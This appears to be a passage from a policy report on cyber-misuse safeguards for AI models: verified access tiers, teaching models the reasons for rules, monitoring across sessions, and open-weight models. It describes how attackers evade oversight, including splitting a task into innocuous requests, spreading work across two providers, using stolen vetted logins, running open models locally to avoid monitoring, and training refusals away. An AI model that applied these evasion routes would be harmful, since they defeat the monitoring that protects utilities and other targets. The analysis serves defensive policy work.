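One response is to check who the user is before the conversation starts. By May 2026, OpenAI had three levels of access. The default version of GPT-5.5 has standard safeguards, verified defenders get fewer refusals at the second level, and GPT-5.5-Cyber allows more hazardous work, such as authorised penetration testing, but requires stricter checks. In OpenAI's examples, the default model declined to write a working demonstration of a published flaw, while the version for verified defenders wrote one. Verified users still can't get help with stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems.

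Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI's approach in April was broader than Anthropic's, which gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. Anthropic has since widened access. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers for security professionals in October, and describes the safeguards on its general models as blocking most cyber work. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced a programme to provide people who protect operational technology with its leading models, on-site engineers and threat research.

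Vetting provides evidence that the model cannot obtain, but most of that evidence is about the person. A verified consultant could still investigate a utility that never hired her. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access requires more confidence about which systems a user is targeting and whether the owner has authorised the work. Intruders can also steal an approved user's login, and Check Point Research reports that criminals already collect credentials for AI services in bulk.

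The tiers are also organised around tasks such as analysing malware and testing exploits. Comparing a utility's maintenance plans is not one of these tasks, so a default model would probably do it for anyone. Restricting such requests to vetted users would inconvenience many people who have nothing to do with security.

Small utilities may be slow to apply for special access even if they qualify. This strengthens the argument that about 100 security leaders made in an open letter during the June restrictions, that the government was disarming defenders. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports their warning that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was filling the gap. GLM-5.2 was only a partial substitute because it lagged behind the leading models in AISI's tests, and intruders could also download it without applying for access.

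### Teaching reasons

Developers can also train a model on why a rule exists, hoping that it will apply the reasons to cases that the training examples missed. Campbell and colleagues want safeguards that assess a user's intent from a longer stretch of conversation. Linder and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably infer intent from what a user writes, so they prefer to judge the technical content. Longer context would reveal some contradictions in what a user says, but a careful intruder could avoid them.

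This kind of training might help most with remarks that a model volunteers. A model that understood the purpose of its safeguards could have treated the Monterrey gateway's importance as a reason to stop. It could do this without a rule about gateways, by judging that it should not be looking for ways into a city's water system for someone it can't identify.

Teaching a model the reasons for refusing works only if the model recognises what the gateway is, and it doesn't remove the model's ability to do the analysis. The model also can't tell from this training who is asking. The utility's own auditor might want exactly the same analysis and would be annoyed if the model stopped.

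### Monitoring across sessions

Linder and colleagues say that judging requests one at a time is necessary but not sufficient, because an intruder can divide a suspicious task into requests that look harmless. They want developers to add controls that assess requests in combination. Someone who asks for a list of servers on Monday and a summary of maintenance contracts on Thursday may have a good reason for each request, but the list and the summary together could reveal a blind spot.

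Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, then deletes nearly all of it to protect customers' privacy. A campaign as long as the Mexican one would outlast that period, so the company would have to notice part of it before the records were deleted. The operator of the Mexican campaign also divided the work between two companies. Anthropic could see the commands and OpenAI could see the analysis of stolen data, but neither could see the whole operation from its own records.

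Monitoring does find intruders. Anthropic's *Security*, a list of the company's announcements, includes a September 2026 report on malicious operations that its staff identified and disrupted over eight months. Check Point Research notes that every operation in its digest came to light through a developer's monitoring or the attackers' own mistakes, and none through the victims' defences. These cases can't be used to estimate how many operations went undetected. Monitoring also has the same difficulty with knowledge inference as a refusal rule, because a company reviewing a suspicious account still has to tell whether the user studying a utility is an intruder or a consultant.

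### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer controlling the model, and the developer loses that control over an open-weight model once someone downloads it. Check Point Research found criminals on underground forums advising others to run open models themselves to avoid monitoring.

Refusal training is still in place when a model is downloaded. Reflection, an AI developer, reports in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These averages cover many kinds of harm and describe Beam as Reflection released it. But Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can choose a model without such safeguards or train the refusals away.

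Filtering training data would be harder to undo than refusal training, because an intruder would have to teach the model what it had never learned. But filtering is the safeguard least suited to an ability that consists largely of careful reading.

Withholding the strongest models limits what intruders can download, but good supporting software can make a weak model more useful. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a very small open-weight model, and the system found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without the hand-built parts, the model had no confirmed findings. The experiment is evidence that skilled builders can compensate for a weak model, at least on a task they know well. Nobody has published a similar test for knowledge inference.
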